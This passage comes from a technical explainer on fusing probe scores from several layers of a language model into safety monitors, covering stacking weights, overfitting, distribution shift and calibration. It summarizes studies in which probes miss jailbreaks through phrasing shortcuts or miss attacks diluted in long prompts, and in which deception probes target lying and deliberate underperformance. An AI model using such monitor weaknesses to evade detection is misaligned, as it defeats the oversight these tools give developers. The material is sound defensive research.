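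Wang and colleagues also describe a 2022 analysis in which Zischke and others found that, in large samples, estimating the weights adds no variability to the combination's performance. This result is compatible with that of Claeskens and colleagues, although the two appear to conflict. The error curve is flat near the best weight, so a small mistake in the weight increases the error in proportion to the square of the mistake. With four times as much data, the typical mistake halves and the added error falls to a quarter, while the random noise in a measured test score only halves. Estimating the weights therefore hurts performance in small samples, but the effect soon becomes too small to measure as the sample grows.

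Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the models and the weights in one step where feasible. For linear probes, the equivalent is early fusion. But their argument concerns large samples, and with six layers and d = 4,096, early fusion has 24,576 weights to fit, compared with six for stacking.

### When equal weights are exactly right

Elliott proves that for unbiased forecasts, equal weights are optimal if and only if every row of Σ has the same sum. This condition holds when all forecasts have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, but it also holds for many less regular matrices.

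Equal weights on the layers maximize d′² when the row sums of Σ are proportional to the layers' separations. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have standardized scores, with a within-class correlation of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.6 between layers 10 and 30, the row sums are 2.4, 2.6 and 2.4. Equal weights are then optimal if the middle layer's separation is about 8 per cent larger than that of the other two. If all three layers have a separation of 2, the best weight on the middle layer is zero, because it adds nothing to the separation that the other two give together. Equal weights are still nearly optimal in that case, with a d′² of 4.86 against 5.00.

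A similar condition applies to averages of probabilities. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that equal weights give the linear pool its best expected Brier score if all the forecasters are equally accurate on average and every pair disagrees equally. The requirement of equal disagreement always holds for two layers, which form only one pair, but it will usually fail for more because neighbouring layers disagree less than distant ones.

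Equal weights can also be a bad choice. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out that poor forecasts had already been screened out of many published comparisons, which favours the average. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can make the average much worse. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues averaged every layer of a network, they got a lower AUROC than with the best layer alone.

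Qian and colleagues also distinguish between matching the best single forecast, without knowing in advance which it is, and beating all of them with the best combination. For K forecasts and a large number T of observations, the unavoidable excess error scales as log(K)/T for the first goal and K log(1 + T/K)/T for the second. With six layers and 1,000 examples, these are 0.002 and 0.03. The constants may differ, but aiming for the best combination clearly takes more data. If one layer contains nearly everything that the others do, accepting the extra error brings no benefit.

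### Why similar layers get unstable weights

When two layers' scores are nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a multiple of the other, Σ⁻¹ greatly magnifies small sampling errors. For example, two standardized scores with correlation ρ = 0.95 have variance 1 + ρ = 1.95 along the direction in which both rise together, and 1 − ρ = 0.05 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. These variances are the eigenvalues of Σ, so multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ divides its first component by 1.95, roughly halving what the layers have in common, and its second by 0.05, which multiplies their difference, and any sampling error in it, by 20.

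Suppose that both layers really have a separation of 1, so equal weights are best. A developer estimates the separations from 20 safe and 20 unsafe cases. By chance alone, the two estimates will typically differ by about 0.1. Sample A gives 1.05 and 0.95, while sample B gives 0.95 and 1.05. To keep things simple, assume that both samples give the correct variances and correlation. For sample A,

Σ⁻¹δ = (1, 1)/1.95 + (0.05, −0.05)/0.05 = (0.51, 0.51) + (1, −1) = (1.51, −0.49)

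Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 1.475 and −0.475. Sample B gives the same two weights in the opposite order.

The next table compares these weights with simpler rules. The training loss is the mean squared error between the combined score, after the best rescaling, and a target of 1 for unsafe cases and 0 for safe ones. A rule that gives every case the same score has a loss of 0.25.

| Weights on the two layers | Loss on sample A | Loss on sample B | AUROC on new data |
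|---|---|---|---|
| 1.475 and −0.475 (fitted to A) | 0.195 | 0.210 | 0.753 |
| −0.475 and 1.475 (fitted to B) | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| 1 and 0 (first layer alone) | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.760 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.763 |

The two sets of fitted weights are very different, yet each has the same loss on its own sample, and using one sample's weights on the other raises the loss by only 0.015. On sample A, weights of 1 and 0 do almost as well as the fitted ones. Because different weights fit the training data almost equally well, chance determines which ones are selected.

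On new data, the fitted weights do worse than either layer alone, but only by 0.007. The gap is small because the layers nearly always agree, so how the weight is divided between them matters little. In the formula of Claeskens and colleagues, a higher correlation increases Var(w) but reduces Var(y₁ − y₂), and the two effects roughly cancel. On familiar data, the error that fitting adds therefore depends mainly on how many weights are fitted, not on how collinear the layers are.

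Unstable weights are still a problem for two reasons. They are weak evidence of which layer matters, since another sample of the same size could reverse them. They also work only as long as the two layers' signals rise and fall together, which may stop being true on new kinds of data.

### Too many weights

A linear classifier with a constant can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, if it has at least as many weights as there are examples and the examples don't lie in some special arrangement. The all-layer probe described earlier has 188,416 weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on about 153,000 transcripts, an unusually large dataset for this field. With one vector per transcript, a probe with that many weights could fit all the labels even if they were shuffled.

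Large probes can still be useful, as Cunningham and colleagues showed. But when a probe has this many weights, good performance on the training data is no evidence that it learned anything general, so the developer has to rely entirely on held-out data. Stacking weights are too few to memorize much of the training data, but the probes they combine can still overfit.

### Stacking on scores the probes have already seen

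Memorization by the probes misleads the stacking step if both use the same examples. Suppose that on new data, layer 10 has a separation of 2, layer 30 has a separation of 1.5, and ρ = 0.5. The probe at layer 30 overfits more, so on the training examples the separations are 3 and 6. If ρ is 0.5 there too, the stacking weights are proportional to

(3 − 0.5 × 6, 6 − 0.5 × 3) = (0, 4.5)

Stacking puts all the weight on the worse layer. The stacked score has an AUROC of 0.86 on new data, compared with 0.92 for equal weights and 0.93 for the best weights. More examples help only to the extent that they reduce overfitting in the probes.

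The remedy is to fit the stacking weights on out-of-fold scores, which come from probes that never saw the example in question:

1. Divide the labelled examples into, say, five parts (folds).
2. For each fold, train every layer's probe on the other four and use it to score the examples in that fold.
3. Fit the stacking weights on the resulting scores.
4. Retrain each layer's probe on all the examples, and combine the new probes with the weights from step 3.

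This requires training each probe six times instead of once, which takes little extra computation because the network has to process each text only once. The weights are also slightly mismatched to the final probes, because the developer fitted them to probes trained on four-fifths of the data. The final probes, trained on all of it, may be a little better, and their scores may be on a slightly different scale.

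Related examples must go in the same fold, or the probes will score examples very close to ones they were trained on. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the most frequent letter of a word from a model's activations. With a pool of about 100 words and random folds, the same words appeared in training and testing, and the probes reached 100 per cent accuracy by memorizing them. When each word was kept in a single fold, accuracy fell to 36 per cent, barely above the 31 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. A much larger vocabulary, again with each word in one fold, gave 85 per cent, because the smaller pool had left too few words to learn from. For jailbreaks, all rewordings of the same attack should go in one fold.

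### Choosing layers on the test data

A developer can overfit without fitting any weights by testing every layer and reporting the best one. That layer's score is partly luck, so it will tend to be lower on new data.

Acharya and colleagues measured this selection optimism in 16 models, probing 12 evenly spaced layers in each. Their tasks concerned spelling rather than safety and had about 800 examples each. Picking the best layer after seeing all the results gave an accuracy 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than picking the layer on two folds and testing it on the third. The true optimism may be slightly larger, because the probes used to pick a layer had partly trained on the fold used to test it.

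A rough calculation gives an effect of similar size. At an accuracy of 0.8 on 800 examples, the standard error is about 0.014. If 12 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 0.023 too high. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would be only about 0.007 too high, because chance would mostly raise or lower all the layers' measured accuracies together.

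Even an optimism of 0.007 matters when combining layers helps as little as it did for Lee and colleagues. Safety monitors also have fewer unsafe test cases. If recall is about 50 per cent on 100 unsafe cases, the same calculation gives an optimism of 2.6 percentage points at a correlation of 0.9, and 8 points with independent errors. Choosing among subsets of layers creates more chances for one to score well by luck, since there are 3.8 million ways to pick six layers out of 40.

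A developer can avoid overfitting the choice of layers by choosing them on separate data or fixing them in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the same six depths for every model and drop only layers that fail to learn. They also stop training all six probes at the same point, chosen by average validation loss, so they select one stopping point instead of six. The drawback of fixing the depths is that mediocre and redundant layers stay in the average.

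### Restricting the weights

Once the scores are out-of-fold, a developer can limit how far the weights move in response to noise.

A developer can require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that these constraints have the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances. In the example with separations of 2 and 1.5 and ρ = 0.9, the non-negativity constraint gives the weaker layer a weight of zero, just as an estimate of ρ = 0.75 would. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone found in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that, under these constraints, fitted weights remain viable with many forecasts. Non-negative weights prevent the developer from subtracting noise that the layers share. Making the weights sum to one doesn't affect how cases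 rank, but it rules out extremizing unless the developer fits an overall scale afterwards.

In **shrinkage toward equal weights**, the developer takes a weighted average of the fitted weights and equal ones. This keeps some noise subtraction but shifts weight back toward poor layers. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step method by Diebold and Shin that addresses this by first dropping some forecasts, then shrinking the remaining weights toward equality.

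**A ridge penalty** adds a constant k to the diagonal of Σ, which multiplies the fitted component along each direction by e/(e + k), where e is that direction's eigenvalue. With k = 0.2 and ρ = 0.95, the shared component keeps 91 per cent of its size and the unstable difference keeps only 20 per cent. The penalty shrinks a small difference whether it is noise or a useful signal. It also works for early fusion, where the other two remedies make little sense because individual activations have no natural sign.

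The table applies each remedy to two cases. In the first, the weights come from sample A above, although equal weights would be best. In the second, the developer has estimated everything correctly, and the best weight for the weaker layer is negative.

| Rule | AUROC when the fitted difference is noise | AUROC when it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted weights | 0.753 | 0.933 |
| Non-negative, summing to one | 0.760 | 0.921 |
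| Halfway to equal weights | 0.760 | 0.926 |
| Ridge penalty, k = 0.2 | 0.763 | 0.921 |
| Equal weights | 0.763 | 0.898 |

Every restriction helps in the first case and hurts in the second. The developer can choose how strong to make the restriction by cross-validation within the training data. The options should include the simple average, which Qian and colleagues treat as one more candidate forecast.

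### How many unsafe examples are enough

In the Gaussian model, fitting m weights to n unsafe cases and plenty of safe ones gives a d′² about (m − 1)/n lower, on average, than perfect weights would. Learned weights therefore beat equal weights when n exceeds (m − 1)/g, where g is the gain in d′² from replacing equal weights with perfect ones.

| Layers | Gain in d′² from perfect weights | Unsafe cases needed to break even |
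|---|---|---|
| 3 equally good layers, as in the example above | 0.14 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 780 |
| Any number, if equal weights are optimal | 0 | Never |

A few hundred unsafe examples are often enough to learn weights for a handful of layers, provided that the scores are out-of-fold. With forty layers, the same number may be too few unless the developer restricts the weights. These figures are for independent examples. A hundred rewordings of one jailbreak may provide little more information than a single example.

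## What distribution shift does to a combined score

So far, the drawback of learned weights has been estimation error, which shrinks as a developer collects more data from the same source. But under distribution shift, the best weights for the old data may be wrong for the new data, however precisely the developer estimated them. Equal weights are less sensitive to some kinds of shift, but they can't correct an error that every layer makes.

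### What can change

In the Gaussian model, the performance of a combined score depends on three properties of the layer scores, all of which can change on new data. A fourth change happens in the activations, before a probe turns them into a score.

A new topic may raise the scores of safe and unsafe cases equally. The ranking of those cases and the AUROC then stay the same, but more cases exceed the old threshold. If the gap between the safe and unsafe means shrinks instead, AUROC falls.

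**The spread.** If scores vary more within each class, d′ falls even when the gap stays the same.

Layer scores that were correlated on the old data may be less correlated on the new data. Weights that subtract one layer's score from another's would then remove less noise.

Distribution shift can change the direction that separates unsafe from safe activations, while a probe keeps measuring along the direction it learned. Suppose the difference between the average unsafe and safe vectors is parallel to the probe's direction on the old data. If that difference turns by 60 degrees on the new data and keeps its length, the gap in average scores halves. At 90 degrees the gap disappears, and beyond that the probe ranks cases backwards. The layer scores alone don't show whether the gap changed for this reason or another. But the information is still in the activations, so a new probe at the same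 layer could recover it.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found signs of such a turn in probes that estimate whether a model's answers are correct. Linear probes still worked well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but much less well when trained on one kind and tested on another.

Averaging helps with changes that differ from layer to layer. Suppose the change in the gap has variance τ² at each of L layers, and the changes at any two layers have correlation r. The change in the average gap then has variance

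τ²(r + (1 − r)/L)

This is the earlier formula for averaging noise, so adding layers again reduces only the second term. For example, if six layers each have a gap of 2 and one loses its whole signal, the average gap falls only to 1.67. If every layer instead loses half its signal, the average gap falls to 1, the same as the gap at each layer.

### Two layers after a shift

The earlier example had two layers with separations of 2 and 1.5 and a within-class correlation of 0.9, for which the best weights were 0.65 and −0.30. Suppose that a new kind of attack lowers the first layer's separation to 1.3 and changes nothing else. With the old weights, the gap in the combined score was

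0.65 × 2 − 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.85

and it is now

0.65 × 1.3 − 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.395

The standard deviation within each class is still √(0.65² + 0.30² − 2 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.9) = 0.40, so d′ falls from 2.12 to 0.98. With equal weights of 1, the gap falls from 3.5 to 2.8 and the standard deviation is √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.95, so d′ falls only from 1.80 to 1.44.

| Rule | d′ | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
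|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 2.12 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.76 | 42% → 9% |
| Equal weights | 1.80 → 1.44 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 30% → 19% |
| First layer alone | 2.00 → 1.30 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 37% → 15% |
| Second layer alone | 1.50 → 1.50 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 20% → 20% |

The fitted weights are the best rule before the shift and the worst after it. They take the difference between two similar scores, which leaves a small gap and little noise, so a modest change in one layer is large by comparison. Each loss of 0.1 in the first layer's separation lowers d′ by 0.16 with the fitted weights, 0.10 with the first layer alone and 0.05 with equal weights.

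Equal weights outperform the fitted ones once the first layer's separation falls below 1.71, which doesn't take a large shift. Below 0.69, the fitted rule ranks cases backwards, even though each layer alone still tends to score unsafe cases higher than safe ones.

But other shifts favour the fitted weights. The next table gives AUROC after several changes to the original example.

| Change | Fitted weights | Equal weights | First layer alone |
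|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| First layer's separation falls by 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Second layer's separation falls by 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Both separations fall by 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| First layer's standard deviation grows by half | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The fitted weights do best when both layers lose the same amount of signal, because subtraction cancels part of the shared loss along with the shared noise. They even improve when only the second layer loses signal. Equal weights are therefore not safer against every shift, but a change in any single layer affects them little, which helps when a developer doesn't know which layer will change.

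### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

The effect on real layers depends on which of these changes occur in practice. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested combinations of layers on nine open models with 1.2 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts and read the last token of each prompt at every layer.

They compared two readouts, or ways of turning a layer's activations into a score. One is an ordinary linear probe, and the other is the mass-mean probe, which uses only the class averages. They then stacked each readout's scores across all layers. The baseline was the single layer whose linear probe did best on validation data.

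On new prompts from the same seven benchmarks, the stacked linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.954, the best single layer 0.941 and the stacked class means 0.911. Sim and Park then trained each method on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each benchmark in turn. The table shows AUROC on the omitted benchmark, averaged over the nine models.

| Benchmark left out | Best single layer | Stacked linear probes | Stacked class means |
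|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.799 | 0.877 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.937 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.965 | 0.920 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.868 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Stacking linear probes improved on the best single layer by 0.013 on familiar benchmarks and by 0.047 on unfamiliar ones. This fits the earlier evidence that using several layers reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. In the most extreme case, the smallest Qwen model on WildJailbreak, the layer that scored best in validation reached 0.600, while the stacked probes reached 0.905.

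The drop in scores from familiar to unfamiliar benchmarks is harder to interpret. The familiar scores come from one test set that mixes all seven benchmarks, while the unfamiliar scores are averages over separate benchmarks. If some benchmarks contain more unsafe prompts than others, a probe can do well on the mixed set partly by recognizing which benchmark a prompt comes from. Comparisons between methods on the same data don't have this problem.

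Stacked class means scored 0.043 below stacked linear probes on familiar benchmarks but matched them on unfamiliar ones. Before comparing the methods, Sim and Park had marked BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as hard. When they left out one of these, the class means averaged 0.839, the linear probes 0.822 and the single layer 0.792. The class means' lead over the linear probes came almost entirely from ToxicChat, since they did worse on BeaverTails and nearly the same on PKU-SafeRLHF.

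### How much separation survives

To explain the result, Sim and Park measured how far apart each readout places safe and unsafe prompts, and averaged this separation over the last third of the layers. They then divided the separation on the benchmark left out of training by the separation on the six training benchmarks.

| Readout | All seven benchmarks | Three hard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.43 | 0.31 |
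| Projection onto the class-mean difference | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Distance to each class mean | 1.21 | 0.95 |

A single benchmark can be easier than a mixture of six others, so ratios above 1 don't show that the class means improved under shift.

The linear probe's ratios look alarming, but they exaggerate the effect of shift. The denominator comes from the prompts that Sim and Park used to fit the probes, so overfitting inflates it. Other measurements in the paper allow a fairer comparison. Converted to d′, the linear probes' average separation at these layers was:

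- about 4.0 on their own training prompts, when one of the hard benchmarks was left out
- 2.2 on new prompts from all seven familiar benchmarks
- 1.5 on new prompts from the three hard benchmarks, when those were part of the training data
- 1.2 on the hard benchmarks when they were left out

The linear probes' separation fell from 4.0 to 1.2, which gives the ratio of 0.31, but most of this fall comes from overfitting and the difficulty of the three benchmarks. Leaving one of these hard benchmarks out of training lowered the probes' separation on them from 1.5 to 1.2, so they kept about 80 per cent of it. This estimate is rough because the 1.5 is for the three benchmarks mixed together. The class means still did better on the hard benchmarks, with a d′ of about 1.3, but their advantage was much smaller than the ratios suggest.

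The study mainly tests readouts and gives little evidence about how to weight layers. Both stacks learn their layer weights in the same way, so the difference between them must come from the probes within each layer. Averaging the same linear probes with equal weights would show whether the learned weights helped or hurt on unfamiliar benchmarks, but Sim and Park don't report that comparison.

### When every layer learns the same shortcut

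Other studies find larger losses, often because the probes learned a feature that happened to correlate with the label. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8 per cent of familiar prompts, but caught between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

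These collections contain only harmful prompts, and the threshold stayed fixed. The low recall could therefore mean that the probes no longer separated the classes, or that all the new scores were lower and a different threshold would have worked. A further test suggested that the probes had learned how harmful prompts are usually phrased. The researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts. When the researchers reworded these harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 per cent as harmless.

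Using another layer didn't help much. On three of the models, probes caught 23 to 33 per cent of the prompts in one unfamiliar collection at the first layer, 32 to 46 per cent at a middle layer and 34 to 43 per cent at the last layer. Probes at different layers could have similar rates and still miss different prompts. But if they all rely on phrasing, they will mostly miss the same ones, and averaging their scores won't correct the error.

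*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that standard tests can hide such shortcuts. Fomin trained linear probes on four models, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. Cross-validation with random folds gave AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. Testing on one held-out dataset at a time lowered the range to 0.829 to 0.920.

Eleven of these datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe that can identify the dataset can label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified the dataset from a model's activations 89 per cent of the time. No combination of layer and token position was best on every dataset. Results also varied between models. Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model detected 98.9 per cent of one unfamiliar set of attacks on AI agents, while probes on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

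Adding layers can't fix failures caused by how a probe combines tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that all read one middle layer to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent of those hidden in very long prompts.

Suppose that 100 harmful tokens in a million-token prompt score 5 each and the rest score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The same dilution would happen at every layer, so averaging over layers wouldn't restore the signal. A probe that takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3 per cent of the long attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

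### Is the wrong layer to blame?

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and concluded that they fail on new data mainly because different kinds of deception lie along different directions in the activations. A probe trained on one kind therefore doesn't transfer well to another, even at the layer that is best for the new kind. If the main problem were instead that the best layer had moved, combining layers would probably help a great deal.

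According to an online summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the researchers compared three probes:

1. a probe trained and used at the best layer for the original kind of deception
2. the same weights applied at the best layer for the new kind
3. a new probe trained at that second layer, but still on the original kind of deception

Changing layers lowered AUROC by 0.048 on the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 on the 27-billion-parameter one, and AUROC remained far below what was achievable on the new kind of deception. If the choice of layer were the problem, the third probe should have transferred much better than the first.

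Layer choice mattered more for the answer-reliability probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 is chance, a probe on a middle layer of a Llama model scored 0.63 on familiar short answers, and a probe on the last layer scored 0.54. In four tests on unfamiliar data, the middle-layer probe scored 0.26 to 0.46 and the last-layer probe scored −0.14 to 0.26. A combined score fitted on familiar data might give the two layers nearly equal weight, although only the middle layer still works reasonably well after the shift.

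Even a detector that can use the whole network may not transfer to new types of data. Anthropic collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to classify whether they had lied. AUROC reached 0.95 on familiar types of lie but about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out of training. A fine-tuned model can already combine information from all its layers in complicated ways, so a better rule for combining layer scores is unlikely to solve this problem on its own.

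Some probes have also transferred well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of instructed or role-played deception, and these reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on more realistic tests with a 70-billion-parameter model. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. It also reports transfer between role-played lies and a bluffing game, though the evidence was strongest for transfer across languages. Translation may be an easier shift than a new kind of deception, because it changes the words but can leave the situation and the reason for lying the same.

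### Training on more varied data

A direct remedy is to train on more kinds of data, so that shortcuts stop predicting the label. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports a case where this worked well. Its probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text but did far worse when the models wrote in styles such as pirate speech or Shakespearean English. For the largest model, the average over eight styles was 0.485 according to the online summary, no better than chance. After the researchers added four of the styles to the training data, average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest.

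This makes it unlikely that the signal had disappeared from the activations. It doesn't show that the probes would recognize a new kind of deception, because only the style changed. The honest and deceptive examples also differed in the instructions the model received, and the probes may have detected those instructions.

Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones, which reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 88 per cent to 1.3 per cent but made training cost 22 times as much. Another of their probes, which uses the highest ten-token average, came close to the same result without any long training prompts, so changing the probe can sometimes replace collecting more data.

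A single probe may also miss some kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions used to create the training examples explain 70 per cent of a deception probe's performance. Probes designed for particular types of deception improved detection by 20 per cent on average across ten scenarios. To benefit from these specialised probes, a developer has to know which types to expect, or run several probes and accept the extra false alarms.

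### Choosing weights on data from new sources

Leaving out whole sources can also help a developer fit the layer weights. Each fold used to compute the out-of-fold scores should be a complete dataset, so that the probes are scored on a source they weren't trained on. The stacking step then learns which layers remain useful on unfamiliar data.

In the two-layer example, suppose that one source has separations of (2, 1.5) and another has (1.3, 1.5). The average is (1.65, 1.5), for which Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to

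(1.65 − 0.9 × 1.5, 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.65) = (0.30, 0.015)

The negative weight disappears. Compared with the weights fitted to the first source alone, these weights lower the AUROC on the first source from 0.93 to 0.92 and raise it on the second from 0.76 to 0.82.

Fomin uses a related check to find features that depend on a particular dataset. He refits the classifier without each dataset in turn and divides each feature's new weight by its original weight. The lowest of these ratios measures how stable the feature is. A ratio near 1 means the weight barely depends on any one dataset, and a negative ratio means its sign reversed. He applied this to features extracted from the activations, but a developer could do the same with layer weights. If a layer's weight changes from −0.30 to 0.05 when one dataset is left out, its negative weight is probably not safe to rely on.

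Thousands of prompts from seven benchmarks provide only seven examples of how data can change, and all seven may share features that real attacks lack. Fomin also warns that testing on held-out datasets doesn't measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Looking for stable directions

Another approach is to restrict a probe to directions that keep their meaning on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, and kept the first 100.

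The researchers then searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer best. They used labels from the new tests to choose the components, but fit the probe's weights only on role-play data. On average, the search selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the test. The table shows AUROC on the two harder tests.

| Components | Lying about insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
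|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Selected with labels from the new test | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Selected by a language model without those labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The second row shows that useful directions existed, but a developer facing a new attack wouldn't have the labels needed to find them. For the third row, a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This recovered most of the possible gain on one test and a quarter of it on the other.

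Removing directions that identify the dataset seems less promising than selecting good ones. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, and accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, probably because some directions that identify a dataset also help to detect attacks. None of the seven standard remedies he tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

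Yoo and Skapars used only one layer of one model, so it isn't known whether stable directions at different layers make different mistakes. If they do, averaging their scores would be more useful than averaging the scores of ordinary probes that rely on the same shortcut.

### Disagreement between layers as a warning

Layers that usually agree might disagree when the data change, and a developer could measure this disagreement without labels. The earlier tests on BERT-like models provide some indirect evidence, since accounting for how layers' anomaly scores normally vary together sometimes helped to detect text from an unfamiliar dataset. But direct tests of whether disagreement between safety probes can reveal distribution shift are hard to find.

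The closest evidence from safety probes is discouraging. Sim and Park's detector, Geometry-Lite, summarizes how scores change from layer to layer, including where they first cross from safe to unsafe and how much they fluctuate. On familiar benchmarks, AUROC rose only from 0.954 to 0.955 when these features were added to ones describing how high or low the scores are. On the hard benchmarks left out of training, AUROC stayed at 0.821, and recall at a 5 per cent false-positive rate fell from 29.8 to 29.1 per cent. But these features were used to detect unsafe prompts, and they could still help detect unfamiliar data.

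The two-layer example shows when such an alarm could work. Among safe cases, the difference between the two scores averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.45. If a new topic raises the first layer's scores by 0.7 but doesn't affect the second layer's, the average difference rises to 0.7. An average over 1,000 conversations would typically vary by only about 0.014 by chance, so the change would be obvious. If the topic raises both layers' scores by 0.7, the difference doesn't change, so the alarm can't detect the shift.

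The alarm also misses the shift that did the most damage, in which the first layer's separation fell from 2 to 1.3. Before that shift, the average difference on unsafe cases was 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Afterwards it is 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2, closer to the safe average of 0. The layers' disagreement on unsafe cases therefore becomes less unusual just when the fitted weights stop working. Disagreement is better suited to detecting changes in ordinary traffic than to detecting new attacks.

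A developer can instead measure how far a case is from the training data and rely less on the probe as that distance grows. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* tests a method called Hybrid Back-Off, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to gradually shift weight from the probe to the probability the model assigned to its own answer. For short answers from the Llama model, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and the probe alone scored 0.63. In the three tests furthest from the training data, the combination scored 0.57 and the probe scored 0.26 to 0.35.

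The fallback signal alone also scored 0.57 in those three tests, so the method succeeded by relying on the fallback instead of the probe. For long answers, where the fallback was no better than chance, the combination scored 0.20 on familiar data, below the probe's 0.32, and about zero on most unfamiliar data. The method also ranks each case against the whole test set, so a monitor that scores conversations as they arrive would need a fixed reference set instead. For safety monitoring, the fallback would have to be a detector that still works on unfamiliar cases, such as a separate language model. Another layer of the same network may not work on those cases.

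## Calibrating the combined score

A combined score can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities, even on data like the training data. Its threshold can also produce far more false alarms in use than in testing. Correcting the probabilities requires both safe and unsafe labelled cases, while setting a threshold for a given false-positive rate requires only safe ones.

### Measuring calibration

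To check calibration, a researcher groups test cases by their stated probability of being unsafe, then compares that probability with the share of cases in each group that were unsafe. Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 conversations one of three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Conversations | Unsafe | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 3 points |
| 30% | 150 | 30 | 20% | 10 points |
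| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.049. The Brier score, or average squared error, is 0.056.

Replacing each stated probability with the observed share would lower the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.052. The AUROC would stay at 0.84 because the groups would keep their order. Any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, since AUROC depends only on which of two cases scores higher. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't change either.

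A low ECE doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor that gave every conversation the base rate of 7.6 per cent as its score would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and its Brier score would be 0.070, worse than before.

ECE can also be low despite serious errors when unsafe cases are rare. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 out of a million conversations a 90 per cent probability of being unsafe, but only 10 per cent of them are. If all its other probabilities are correct, the ECE is only 0.0008, although the probabilities that someone would act on are 80 percentage points too high.

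Calibration matters most when a developer sets the threshold by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is a hundred times worse, expected harm is lowest when the developer flags every case with a probability above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, this rule flags too many cases or too few.

### How fusion disturbs calibration

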